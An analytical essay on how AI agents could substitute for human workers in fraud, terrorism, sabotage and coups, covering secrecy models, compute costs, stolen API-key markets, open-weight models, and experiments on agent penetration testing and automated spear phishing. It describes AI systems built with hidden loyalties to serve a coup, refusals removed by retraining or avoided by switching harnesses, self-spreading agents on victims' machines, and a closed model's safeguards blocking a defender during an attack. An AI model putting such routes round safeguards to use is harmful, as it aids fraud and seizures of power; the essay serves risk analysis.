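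OHCHR cites an estimate that the industry in the Mekong region takes in $43.8 billion a year, or about $146,000 for each of 300,000 workers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime puts victims' losses in 2025 at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, according to ABC News' *International criminal groups use technology to expand in, beyond Asia* (2026), so the amount per worker may be at least twice as high.

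Of the three operations, the compounds are the best evidence that labour limits harm. Their operators want workers badly enough to deceive them, imprison them and sell them to other operators. But the compounds also show that a determined criminal industry can find very large numbers of people. In February 2025, some 7,000 people left compounds on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in little more than two weeks, but compounds tend to reopen or move after raids and quickly replace the people they lose. Agents would help this industry more by removing the need for recruiters, guards and locked dormitories than by relieving a shortage of workers.

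That change has begun in a limited way. Fake job advertisements ask for good English and a college education, but AI translation now lets the gangs approach victims in many languages at once. OHCHR also describes growing use of AI to write scripts and pick targets, although the scams often still need a person to deal with the victim. Researchers have since tested language models in that role. Compounds also force some workers to open bank accounts for laundering money, the step that once held back password thieves.

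We have payrolls to examine because all three organisations managed to recruit at scale. A group that wanted to run a similar fraud but could not staff it would have had no payroll to leak. The cases are therefore good evidence of what labour cost those who succeeded, but not of how many others gave up for lack of people.

### Why secrecy keeps groups small

None of these operations was well hidden. The Internet Research Agency was a registered company with an office at a known address. OHCHR quotes the UN Office on Drugs and Crime as saying that large scam centres "could not exist without some official complicity". Groups without such protection have to hide, which limits their size even when they can afford more people.

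Leaders of a violent group must keep control of their members while staying hidden, but most ways of keeping control make it harder to hide. Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton, made this problem the subject of *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). He had earlier modeled it in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008). In the model, a leader knows which target, *θ*, would best serve the cause, but an operative does not. The leader can send a message about the target, but doing so makes the government more likely to find the group. The operative would rather attack *θ* − *d*, where *d* measures how far the two disagree.

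Even if *d* is zero, the leader must choose between a well-informed operative and a well-hidden one. If *d* is large, the operative also has reason to doubt what the leader says, and the leader may have to punish disobedience in someone who is armed and could go to the police.

Shapiro gives several reasons why *d* is rarely zero. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Cells in hiding get different news than their leaders do, and isolation can lead them to value action for its own sake. In 2005 senior members of al-Qaida in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, because otherwise the local people would turn on them. To control such cells, leaders ask for reports and accounts. Groups as different as the Red Brigades, al-Qaida and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo produced ordinary office paperwork, which the police could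 obtain.

The book tests the theory on 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups active since 1880, as well as on case studies and captured documents. Terrorists who write memoirs are an unusual sample, but Shapiro argues that they probably play down quarrels and leave out dull administrative detail, so their memoirs should understate the evidence for the theory. In a review of the book, Marone (2014) points to a case in Northern Ireland that is harder for the theory to explain. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA reorganised its military wing into cells and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to new "organizational technology" and considers such innovations rare, but Marone asks whether the tradeoff is as rigid as the theory implies.

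Agents might be another such innovation. The owner of a copy can give it a long briefing without sending a courier or arranging a meeting, although the copy may still misread the briefing or refuse to act on it, and the provider may keep a record.

Shapiro concludes that the burdens of secrecy normally prevent attacks as large as those of 11 September 2001. According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), he treats al-Qaida in Afghanistan before those attacks as an exception because it had a degree of safety that terrorist groups no longer have.

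A simple calculation shows how the risk grows with size. Suppose that each of *n* members has a chance *p* of exposing the group in a given year, by talking, making a mistake or attracting suspicion. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one member exposes the group is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 1%, the risk is about 10% for a group of 10 and 63% for a group of 100. The risk also grows with time, and reaches about 40% for a group of 10 that needs five years to prepare.

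Independence is a strong assumption, because members share safe houses, chat servers and friends, so whatever endangers one of them often endangers the rest. In the extreme case, where the group can be exposed only by a single event that exposes everyone, the risk stays at 1% however large the group is. Recruitment may have the opposite effect and raise the risk for large groups. Leaders usually start with the people they trust most, so the hundredth member is probably a greater risk than the tenth.

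The formula also assumes that any exposure ends the group. If a group of a hundred works in ten sealed cells, it still has a 63% chance of losing at least one cell in a year, but on average it loses only about one of the ten. Conti survived an earlier leak and rebuilt its infrastructure after US Cyber Command destroyed it in 2020.

Replacing 99 of the 100 members with copies of a software agent would cut the risk from human members from 63% to 1%. The copies would add a shared risk, because a provider that notices one can stop them all. Using an open-weight model removes that risk, but the agents still leave traces on the systems they attack.

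### Whether Aum Shinrikyo lacked people or skill

In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The sect was not short of people, with about 10,000 followers in Japan, including some science graduates. It also had plenty of money and its own buildings.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with imprisoned members of the sect to explain the results of its weapons programmes. The biological programme failed. The chemical programme produced sarin and was more capable than the subway attack suggested, but the sect struggled to spread either kind of agent effectively. Danzig and colleagues attribute the difference between the programmes partly to the skills of the few people in charge and to practical knowledge that is hard to get from written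 sources. They also found that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes but distorted how members developed and assessed them.

The sect was therefore limited more by a lack of skill than by a lack of people. The biological programme might have succeeded with one or two experienced specialists, but not with several hundred more believers. Secrecy contributed to the shortage of skill, because the sect kept the work within a small trusted circle and could not openly ask outsiders for help.

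Unlike an additional recruit, an agent supplies knowledge as well as labour, and its owner does not have to win its loyalty. How much it would help a group like Aum depends on whether text can replace what specialists learn by practice, and on whether the model refuses. Running a thousand copies of a model that lacks the necessary knowledge would add little.

Aum is also a single case, and writers often cite it because it got further than almost any other non-state group. A small group with one gifted chemist and no followers might have been limited by a lack of workers instead.

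### Refusal as a restraint on power

People who have joined an organisation can still refuse its orders, and refusal has defeated some attempts to seize power. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint.

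Anyone who wants to take over a country needs soldiers to use force and officials to carry out orders. Some of these people will object, resign or warn others, and the leader has to bargain for the support of the rest. If AI systems could do the same work and would obey the leader, the leader would no longer need these people's support. This applies both to a president who wants to stay in office illegally and to a group that starts with very little support.

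Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this obedience might arise. The head of a government or company could openly deploy systems that obey nobody else. Someone with access to training could build in a hidden loyalty, which might pass to later systems if the first ones help develop them. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. The argument mainly concerns systems that outperform human experts in these areas.

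One objection is that refusal often fails to prevent harm. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and the army went in without him. The operators of scam compounds have made hundreds of thousands of people take part in fraud, many of them under threat of violence. If human reluctance is so easy to overcome, replacing people with software agents removes less of a safeguard than it might seem.

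But coercion has drawbacks that obedient software would avoid. Guards must watch the workers, and whoever is in charge must be able to trust the guards. A leader who can replace one general may not be able to replace fifty, and has to find out who is loyal while the attempt is under way. The risk of refusal can restrain a leader even when most people would obey, because the leader doesn't know in advance who will refuse.

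Another objection is that AI systems might refuse more reliably than people. If a developer trains a model to reject any part in an illegal seizure of power, every copy should reject it, with no promotion to hope for and no family to protect. Davidson and colleagues recommend such rules, along with audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the strongest systems. Köbis and colleagues found that people refused to cheat more often than GPT-4, but their experiments involved small stakes and are a poor guide to how either would act in a seizure of power. The strength of the objection depends on who controls the training. Someone who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals from every copy at once, while a commander has no such control over a soldier's conscience.

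Soldiers also hold buildings, roads and airfields, which software alone cannot do. Until machines can do this in large numbers, a coup would still need many people, and an army would switch to machines slowly enough for others to notice.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that cheap autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction, even though each one might kill only a single person. He reasons that a million rifles are of little use without a million people to fire them, whereas a small group could launch as many autonomous weapons as it could obtain, because they find and attack targets without supervision.

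This removes the need for soldiers, but each extra weapon still has to be manufactured and transported to the place of attack, so its cost cannot fall to the price of some tokens. At an illustrative $1,000 each, 100,000 weapons would cost $100 million before storage and transport. That is a small sum for a state but a very large one for most terrorist groups, and governments can watch the suppliers. Russell's point is therefore strongest for states and the groups they supply.

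### Hiring strangers online

People have also become cheaper to hire. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of suspected Russian intelligence officers, and the Russian services began to rely more on strangers recruited through messaging apps. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organised the fire, had taken the job from a Telegram account linked to the Wagner mercenary group. Lithuanian prosecutors say a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius two months later for a promised €10,000 and a car.

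Recruits of this kind need no training and know little about the people who pay them, so the organisers lose almost nothing when a recruit is arrested. The recruits are also hard to control, as Shapiro's theory would predict. Earl went ahead before his contact had approved the attack, and in messages shown in court the contact complained that it would now be impossible to pay him. British courts convicted Earl and several accomplices. Recruits still face a high risk of exposure, which mainly the organisers have escaped.

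Some recruits do not know they are working for anyone hostile. According to the 2018 indictment, the Internet Research Agency arranged for an American to stand outside the White House with a birthday sign for "our boss", and it paid others to promote candidates or stage rallies. An employee had to find each person, invent a story and keep up the conversation, which is work an agent can do.

RentAHuman.ai, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them through the site's programming interfaces. People can use those interfaces too, so this does not prove that 99 agents had decided to hire someone, but some of the patterns suggest automation. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart,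 and some listings gave workers an address for their results that only a program on the poster's own computer could read.

Two researchers independently judged which tasks looked abusive. They sorted these into six classes:

| Class of task | Listings | Typical pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for others to misuse | 8 | $13 |
| Impersonating someone, for example in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
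| Gathering or checking information about places and people | 12 | $10 |
| Inflating social media followings | 5 | $1 |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

The classes contain 35 abusive listings, but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 when they test filters, so abuse made up somewhere between a tenth and a sixth of the sample. They cite earlier research in which about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an older site that had nothing to do with agents, involved abuse such as mass account creation. The new site differs in that a program can write the advertisement, choose the worker and receive the result.

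Although prices were low and the tasks drew a median of 29 applications each, Mehta and Deshkumar report that workers had filled only 0.8% of the 12,049 available places. The sample covers two weeks around the launch of a site that was attracting heavy press coverage, so many of the posters may have been trying it out. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked and sent proof, but never received a reply or any money. Some posters may get small jobs done without paying in this way, in which case the fill rate understates the work performed.

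The legal scholar Joshua Krook has considered what happens if an agent divides a crime among several workers. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* summarises his example, in which different people buy supplies, rent storage and visit a venue. Each task is lawful by itself, and no worker knows enough to have criminal intent. Krook examined twenty combinations of participant and scenario and found that existing law makes the participant directly liable in only one, where a user deliberately gets round a model's safeguards to have it commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on what the person knew or ignored, and in the remaining nine there is none.

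Dividing the work also makes the plan easier to keep secret. A worker who has seen only one harmless task can reveal very little, so *p* is much lower than for a member who knows the plan. But a worker who doesn't know the plan can't notice mistakes or adapt when something goes wrong, and the organiser has to check results that a stranger may have faked.

The advertisements are public, unlike a conversation between conspirators. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to move to another messaging service. The rules picked out 52 of the 303 tasks, with one false alarm. However, Mehta and Deshkumar fitted them to listings they had already read, and a careful poster could reword a request to avoid them.

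## Computing and price data on how many agents can run

A group that replaces people with agents needs computing power instead of recruits. Published prices, together with estimates of the world's stock of AI chips, show roughly what a copy costs and how many copies different users could run.

### What an hour of work costs

According to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, $300 buys about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. That is $60 and $12 per million output tokens, and these prices appear to include the cost of the text the models read. When the prices were recorded in May 2026, Opus 4.7 was one of Anthropic's leading models and Kimi K2.6 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index. Stronger models have since appeared.

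Epoch assumes that users want at least 35 tokens per second. At that speed, one copy of an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour, which costs about $7.60 with Opus 4.7 and $1.50 with Kimi K2.6. A copy costs less if it spends part of the hour waiting for a website to respond.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Those tokens cost $1 to $10, while an engineer would earn $50 to $100 for that hour.

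Agents can cost far more per hour on longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and rates each agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it expects the agent to succeed half the time. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used one of METR's charts to work out what agents cost per hour of human work. The models cost from $0.40 to $40 an hour at the task lengths where they were cheapest, compared with $120 for a software engineer. The cost rose steeply near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, and still failed at half of them.

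These figures probably overstate the cost. Ord warns that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, which might be several times cheaper. His method also divides the spending limit for each task by the time horizon. The limit has to cover the most expensive tasks a model completes, so a typical task may cost much less.

The models are also old. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The cost of any fixed level of ability falls fast, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, but harder tasks often require more steps and so more tokens. Some tasks are therefore still expensive, but they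 are longer than the ones that were expensive in 2025.

METR (2026) has since proposed a direct measure, the expenditure horizon, defined as the budget above which people are better value than agents. It tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. In six long runs, the agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

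GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Computing for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better harness would reduce that cost without improving the final result much. The test covers one problem and omits the newest models.

METR also considers why someone whose agent beats a person for $1,000 can't run it twice for twice the gain. It suggests that agents may find only certain kinds of improvement, and that the first run uses up many of them. More copies are more useful when the work consists of many separate problems. METR points out that a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers can each take one. An attacker with a thousand modest targets can divide the work in much the same way,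 whereas a long intrusion into one well-defended network is more like the speedrun.

### How many copies the hardware can run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that whoever trains a human-level AI system could immediately run an enormous number of copies of it. In a footnote, he assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The training computation would then be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. If the developer kept the same computers for another year, they could run about 300 million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

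The number of copies that can run at once is

*N* = *uR*/*r*,

where *R* is the number of operations per second that the hardware can perform at full speed, *u* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and *r* is the number of operations per second that one copy needs. As an illustration closer to current models, suppose that training takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 100 days. The hardware then performs about 5.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. If a copy needs 10<sup>13</sup>, the same hardware can run 5.8 million copies at full use or 580,000 at 10% use.

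Estimates from Epoch AI can replace most of these assumptions. Its 2025 calculation put OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day, or 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> per second, after allowing for chips reaching only 5–30% of their full speed. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so a copy writing 35 tokens per second needs between 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> and 2.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. OpenAI could therefore run between 5.5 million and 33 million copies at once. Epoch also estimated output from the number of messages that ChatGPT handles, and its combined estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day corresponds to about 6.3 million copies running day and night.

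That calculation covered the equivalent of 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard unit for comparing AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million (range 1.25 to 2.19 million). SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, had 615,000. At the same number of copies per chip, OpenAI could have run about 23 million copies of a model like GPT-5, and SpaceXAI about 8 million. To do so, either company would have had to stop research, training and serving customers.

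Karnofsky's reasoning therefore holds for current models, but the numbers are smaller and the copies are not yet the all-round equals of human workers that he had in mind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar claim about the near future in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though waiting for the physical world or other software to respond may slow them down.

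A running copy is also not the same as a human worker. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from how many tokens equal a day of human work. Counting a person's thoughts at 380 words per minute gives about 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour day, whereas GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's worth of METR's tasks. Epoch stresses that its estimate does not mean OpenAI could do 7 million people's jobs, because there are many tasks the models cannot do at all.

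The number of copies that can run depends even more on how much text each one reads. In Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025, Nvidia's newest chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing, could together generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6. At 35 tokens per second per copy, that is enough to run between 14 million and 570 million copies. The high figure assumes that a copy reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, and the low one that it reads 128,000, which is more typical of agents on long tasks.

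All these numbers are upper bounds on what the hardware can do, so they can't be used to predict how many copies anyone will run, let alone how many will do harm. Most of the capacity already serves paying customers. Epoch estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold. If that continues, access to the strongest models will become more expensive.

### A laboratory, a criminal and the owner of a desktop computer

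Few attackers have nearly as much computing power as a laboratory. At the prices above, $5,000 pays for about 660 hours of running Opus 4.7 or 3,300 hours of running Kimi K2.6. With that, a criminal could run 28 copies of Opus 4.7 or 140 copies of Kimi K2.6 for one day, or about five copies of Kimi K2.6 for a month. The same sum would have paid fewer than three of the Conti gang's employees for a month.

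Someone who runs a model at home pays only for hardware and electricity, but memory is a tight limit. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 GB even when compressed, far more than a desktop graphics card can hold, so the owner has to choose a much smaller model. Suppose the card has 24 GB of memory and can read 1,000 GB per second, the model takes up 15 GB, and each copy needs 1 GB for the text it is working on. Nine copies fit, and the card must read all 24 GB to write one token for each of them, so each copy writes about 42 tokens per second. Real hardware is slower. Epoch compared its calculations with tests of data-centre chips and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their rated reading speed.

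| User | Model | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with all its computing at the end of 2025 | Similar to GPT-5 | About 23 million |
| A criminal who spends $5,000 in one day | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 28 |
| A criminal who spends $5,000 in one day | Kimi K2.6 | About 140 |
| The owner of one desktop computer | A small open-weight model | Nine at most, probably slower than the others |

Large operators also get more output from each chip, because a chip can read the model's weights once and use them for many copies. Epoch estimates that one rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6 can generate about 400,000 tokens per second when requests are short, enough for about 11,000 copies.

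### How attackers get computing

The simplest way to run agents is to buy access to a model from a provider, under a real or false name. People whom a provider will not serve can go to a reseller. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access to leading American models in China.

Attackers can also run open-weight models themselves. To run more than a few copies of a strong one, they have to buy or rent expensive hardware. A company that rents out computers can close an account too, but it normally sees less of what its customers are doing than the provider of a closed model does. Many companies also sell access to open-weight models by the token, which is how most people would use a model as large as Kimi K2.6.

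A third way is to use other people's access keys. A key is a string of characters that lets a program use a provider's models, with the cost charged to the key owner's account. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that thieves took a key from METR in March 2026 and used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was not paying for the tokens, and nobody noticed for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). At Opus 4.7 prices, $600,000 would run about 160 copies continuously for three weeks.

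Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an organised trade in stolen keys to AI services. Some criminal groups now break into systems solely to obtain access to AI. They often sell it through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who replace each key when its credit runs out. The keys most commonly come from customers who accidentally left them in public code, mobile apps or websites. A thief can resell a key or use it for computing at the owner's expense, and is hard to trace because the provider's records point to the owner. Anthropic found one attacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

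Buyers in this market can't trust the sellers. One group offered cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their login details for resale. A stolen key gives access only to the models its owner may use, which limits its value to someone who wants the very best ones. One attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Anthropic says the thieves in these cases took keys from its customers, not from its own systems. The company can see only its own part of the market, and it has a commercial interest in steering buyers towards authorised sellers.

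*Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) reports that the security company Okta found the same trade, with discounts of up to 70–90% on the normal price. At those prices the criminal's $5,000 would buy between three and ten times as many copies. Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and posted on Telegram. The data contained thousands of login tokens that still worked, many for services other than AI, but only a few dozen access keys. Some sellers open fake accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit instead of stealing from individual customers. One such service had almost 900 active users. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that criminal forums also sell an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys.

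Finally, an attacker can run a model on victims' own machines, as researchers have done in an experiment with a self-spreading program. This costs the attacker almost nothing, but few office computers can hold a capable model. A large model split across many small machines runs slowly, because the machines must exchange data over the network for every token. Organisations with AI servers are therefore the most useful victims, but they are also more likely to notice unauthorised use.

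### What slows attackers down

Providers can ban accounts, as Anthropic did in the cases it describes. A ban stops every copy on the account, but an attacker with a supply of keys can switch to another key. One hacktivist had a program that rotated among keys automatically. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off its legitimate owner, so a provider has reason to check first.

Rate limits restrict how many tokens an account can use in a given time. A limit of 100,000 output tokens per minute would hold an account to about 48 copies, each writing 35 tokens per second. An attacker can get around this by using more accounts, but each one takes some effort to obtain and gives the provider another chance to notice the pattern. Owners can also set spending limits on their API keys, which would end a theft like the one at METR much sooner.

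Higher prices would slow attackers who pay for their tokens but not those who use stolen keys. Higher prices would also make each key worth more to a thief, and Chavanne cites the rising cost of using AI as a reason for the black market's growth.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Bans and rate limits do not apply to a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, even if someone later discovers a dangerous use. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that Amodei has warned that open-weight models could lead to widespread and devastating cyberattacks, and said governments may need to restrict their distribution and use. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini that attackers can use similarly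 capable open models, which are cheaper but may be harder to set up. The hacker behind a campaign in September 2026 spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek's models and Claude.

Others argue that open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. When an autonomous agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried to get help from a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help fend off the attack. Such safeguards can hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders have little time during an attack to find a way around them.

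Providers could partly answer this objection by approving trusted defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would help large companies more than small organisations that have not thought to apply. It would also give criminals another target, and Anthropic reports that some have already tried to get into such programmes.

Amodei's company competes with the developers of open-weight models, and Hugging Face's business is built on distributing them, so both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Each side's evidence also consists mainly of single cases. The hacker in the September campaign used a closed model as well as open ones, so the campaign does not show how much less the hacker could have done without the open models. The attack on Hugging Face does not show how often defenders need a model without a provider's safeguards.

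The effect of a restriction would depend on who adopted it. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, so a law that bound only American developers would leave them available. It also could not affect models that people have already downloaded. A restriction on future releases could still preserve closed models' lead over open ones. That would give defenders more time to repair flaws before attackers can search for them without supervision, although repairs have so far been slow.

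## Experiments on what agents cost and how they spread

An hour of an agent's work is cheap, but an attacker also pays for failed attempts. Several experiments gave agents and people the same task and counted the successes of each, so we can compare the cost per success as well as per attempt. Two experiments from 2026 also let agents copy themselves from one machine to another.

### Searching a university network for weaknesses

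*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared agents with ten professional penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. The agents and professionals all worked on the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 devices. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours to work. The researchers built a harness called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model starts further copies to examine particular targets and a separate component checks their findings. The researchers counted only what the agents found in their first ten hours, and scored each finding by its technical difficulty and severity.

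The researchers tested two versions of ARTEMIS. One used only OpenAI's GPT-5, cost $18 an hour and beat five of the ten professionals. The other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, cost $59 an hour and came second overall, beating nine of the ten. An average penetration tester in the United States earns about $60 an hour, so only the GPT-5 version was much cheaper than a professional.

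| | Cost per hour | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18 | 6 | 55% | about $30 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | $59 | 9 | 82% | about $66 |
| Average professional | $60 | 6.9 | 97% | about $87 |

The last column divides the cost of ten hours by the number of valid findings. For the professionals, it uses the average wage rather than the fee they actually received, which would make their figure about $290. The cheaper agent costs roughly a third as much as the professionals, both per hour and per finding, but the better agent costs only slightly less per finding.

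False alarms could remove most of even the cheaper agent's cost advantage. Five of its 11 reports were wrong. In one kind of error, ARTEMIS took a web server's normal response as proof that a login had worked, when the server had sent it back to the login page. If an expert paid $60 an hour needs an hour to check each report, a valid finding costs about $140 with either version of ARTEMIS and $149 with a professional. A company that hires testers has to pay for these checks, while an attacker can let the agent try the flaws out.

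People were better than ARTEMIS at using graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a web page for controlling Windows machines remotely, while ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same page and moved on. The best professionals were also more likely to use one weakness to get further into the network. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was noticing them. ARTEMIS's reliance on text commands sometimes helped. None of the professionals got into one old server, because modern browsers refused to open its login page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in using text commands.

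ARTEMIS ran up to eight copies at once and started a new one whenever a scan turned up something interesting. One professional, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But the professionals varied in what they found. Together they found 49 different flaws, and most of these were each found by only one or two people. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, so the experiment can't show whether ten runs would have found a similar variety or mostly the same flaws.

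The harness mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 beat only two of the professionals when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and finished last in another harness. Two other harnesses produced no findings because their models refused the task, although the same models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS. The price of a model's tokens therefore does not reliably predict the cost of a success.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity they would normally have blocked. A researcher also watched each agent throughout, and the $18 an hour doesn't include that person's time. Lin and colleagues note that the sample was too small for reliable statistical comparisons. The models date from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

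### The price of a message and the price of a click

Phishing allows larger samples, because a trial can measure how many recipients click on a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities and told them they would receive targeted marketing emails. An agent searched the web for each person, found accurate and useful information about 88% of them, and wrote messages based on what it found. 54% of recipients clicked the link in the agent's messages, the same share as for messages by human experts. The figure was 56% when a person could correct the agent's work and 12% for ordinary spam.

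*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal version that reports the same trial, so it adds no independent confirmation. With only about 25 people in each group, the near-identical click rates don't rule out a substantial difference between the agent and the experts.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with 7,741 employees of a German university. Small open-weight models running on a single graphics processor (GPU) wrote personalised messages that had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with about 4% for generic messages written by either a person or a model. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 recipients achieved a click rate of 24.2%.

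| | Cost per message | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, agent | $0.05 | 54% | $0.09 |
| Heiding and colleagues, expert (30 minutes) | $2.75 | 54% | $5.06 |
| Czybik and colleagues, models | $0.03 | 10.0% | $0.30 |
| Czybik and colleagues, researcher (7 minutes) | $0.64 | 24.2% | $2.64 |

Human time in the table costs $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage, which Heiding and colleagues use for an attacker in a low-wage country. At average US wages, the human costs would be about six times as high. In the larger trial, a message written by hand cost about 21 times as much as an automated one, but the handwritten messages drew clicks more often, so each click cost only about nine times as much.

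Heiding and colleagues' comparison overstates the cost of the human work in their trial. They assume 30 minutes of work for every recipient, but the experts wrote one message about research jobs and sent it to everyone in their group. Half an hour of work spread over about 25 people costs 11 cents per person, or roughly 22 cents per click. The agent was still cheaper, at 9 cents. Its advantage would grow in a more varied group, where a single message would work less well.

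The larger trial probably overstates the benefit of personalisation. Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but they could only personalise messages to people they had found public information about, and most people who received generic messages had no such information online. About 600 people who did have public information online also received generic messages, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7. These comparison groups were small, so the factor is uncertain.

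More information about a person did not make the messages more effective. The click rate was 12.7% among people with the shortest profiles and 6.3% among those with the longest. With a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase and drift from specific details. People with extensive public profiles may also be more careful, but their click rates for generic messages were only slightly lower.

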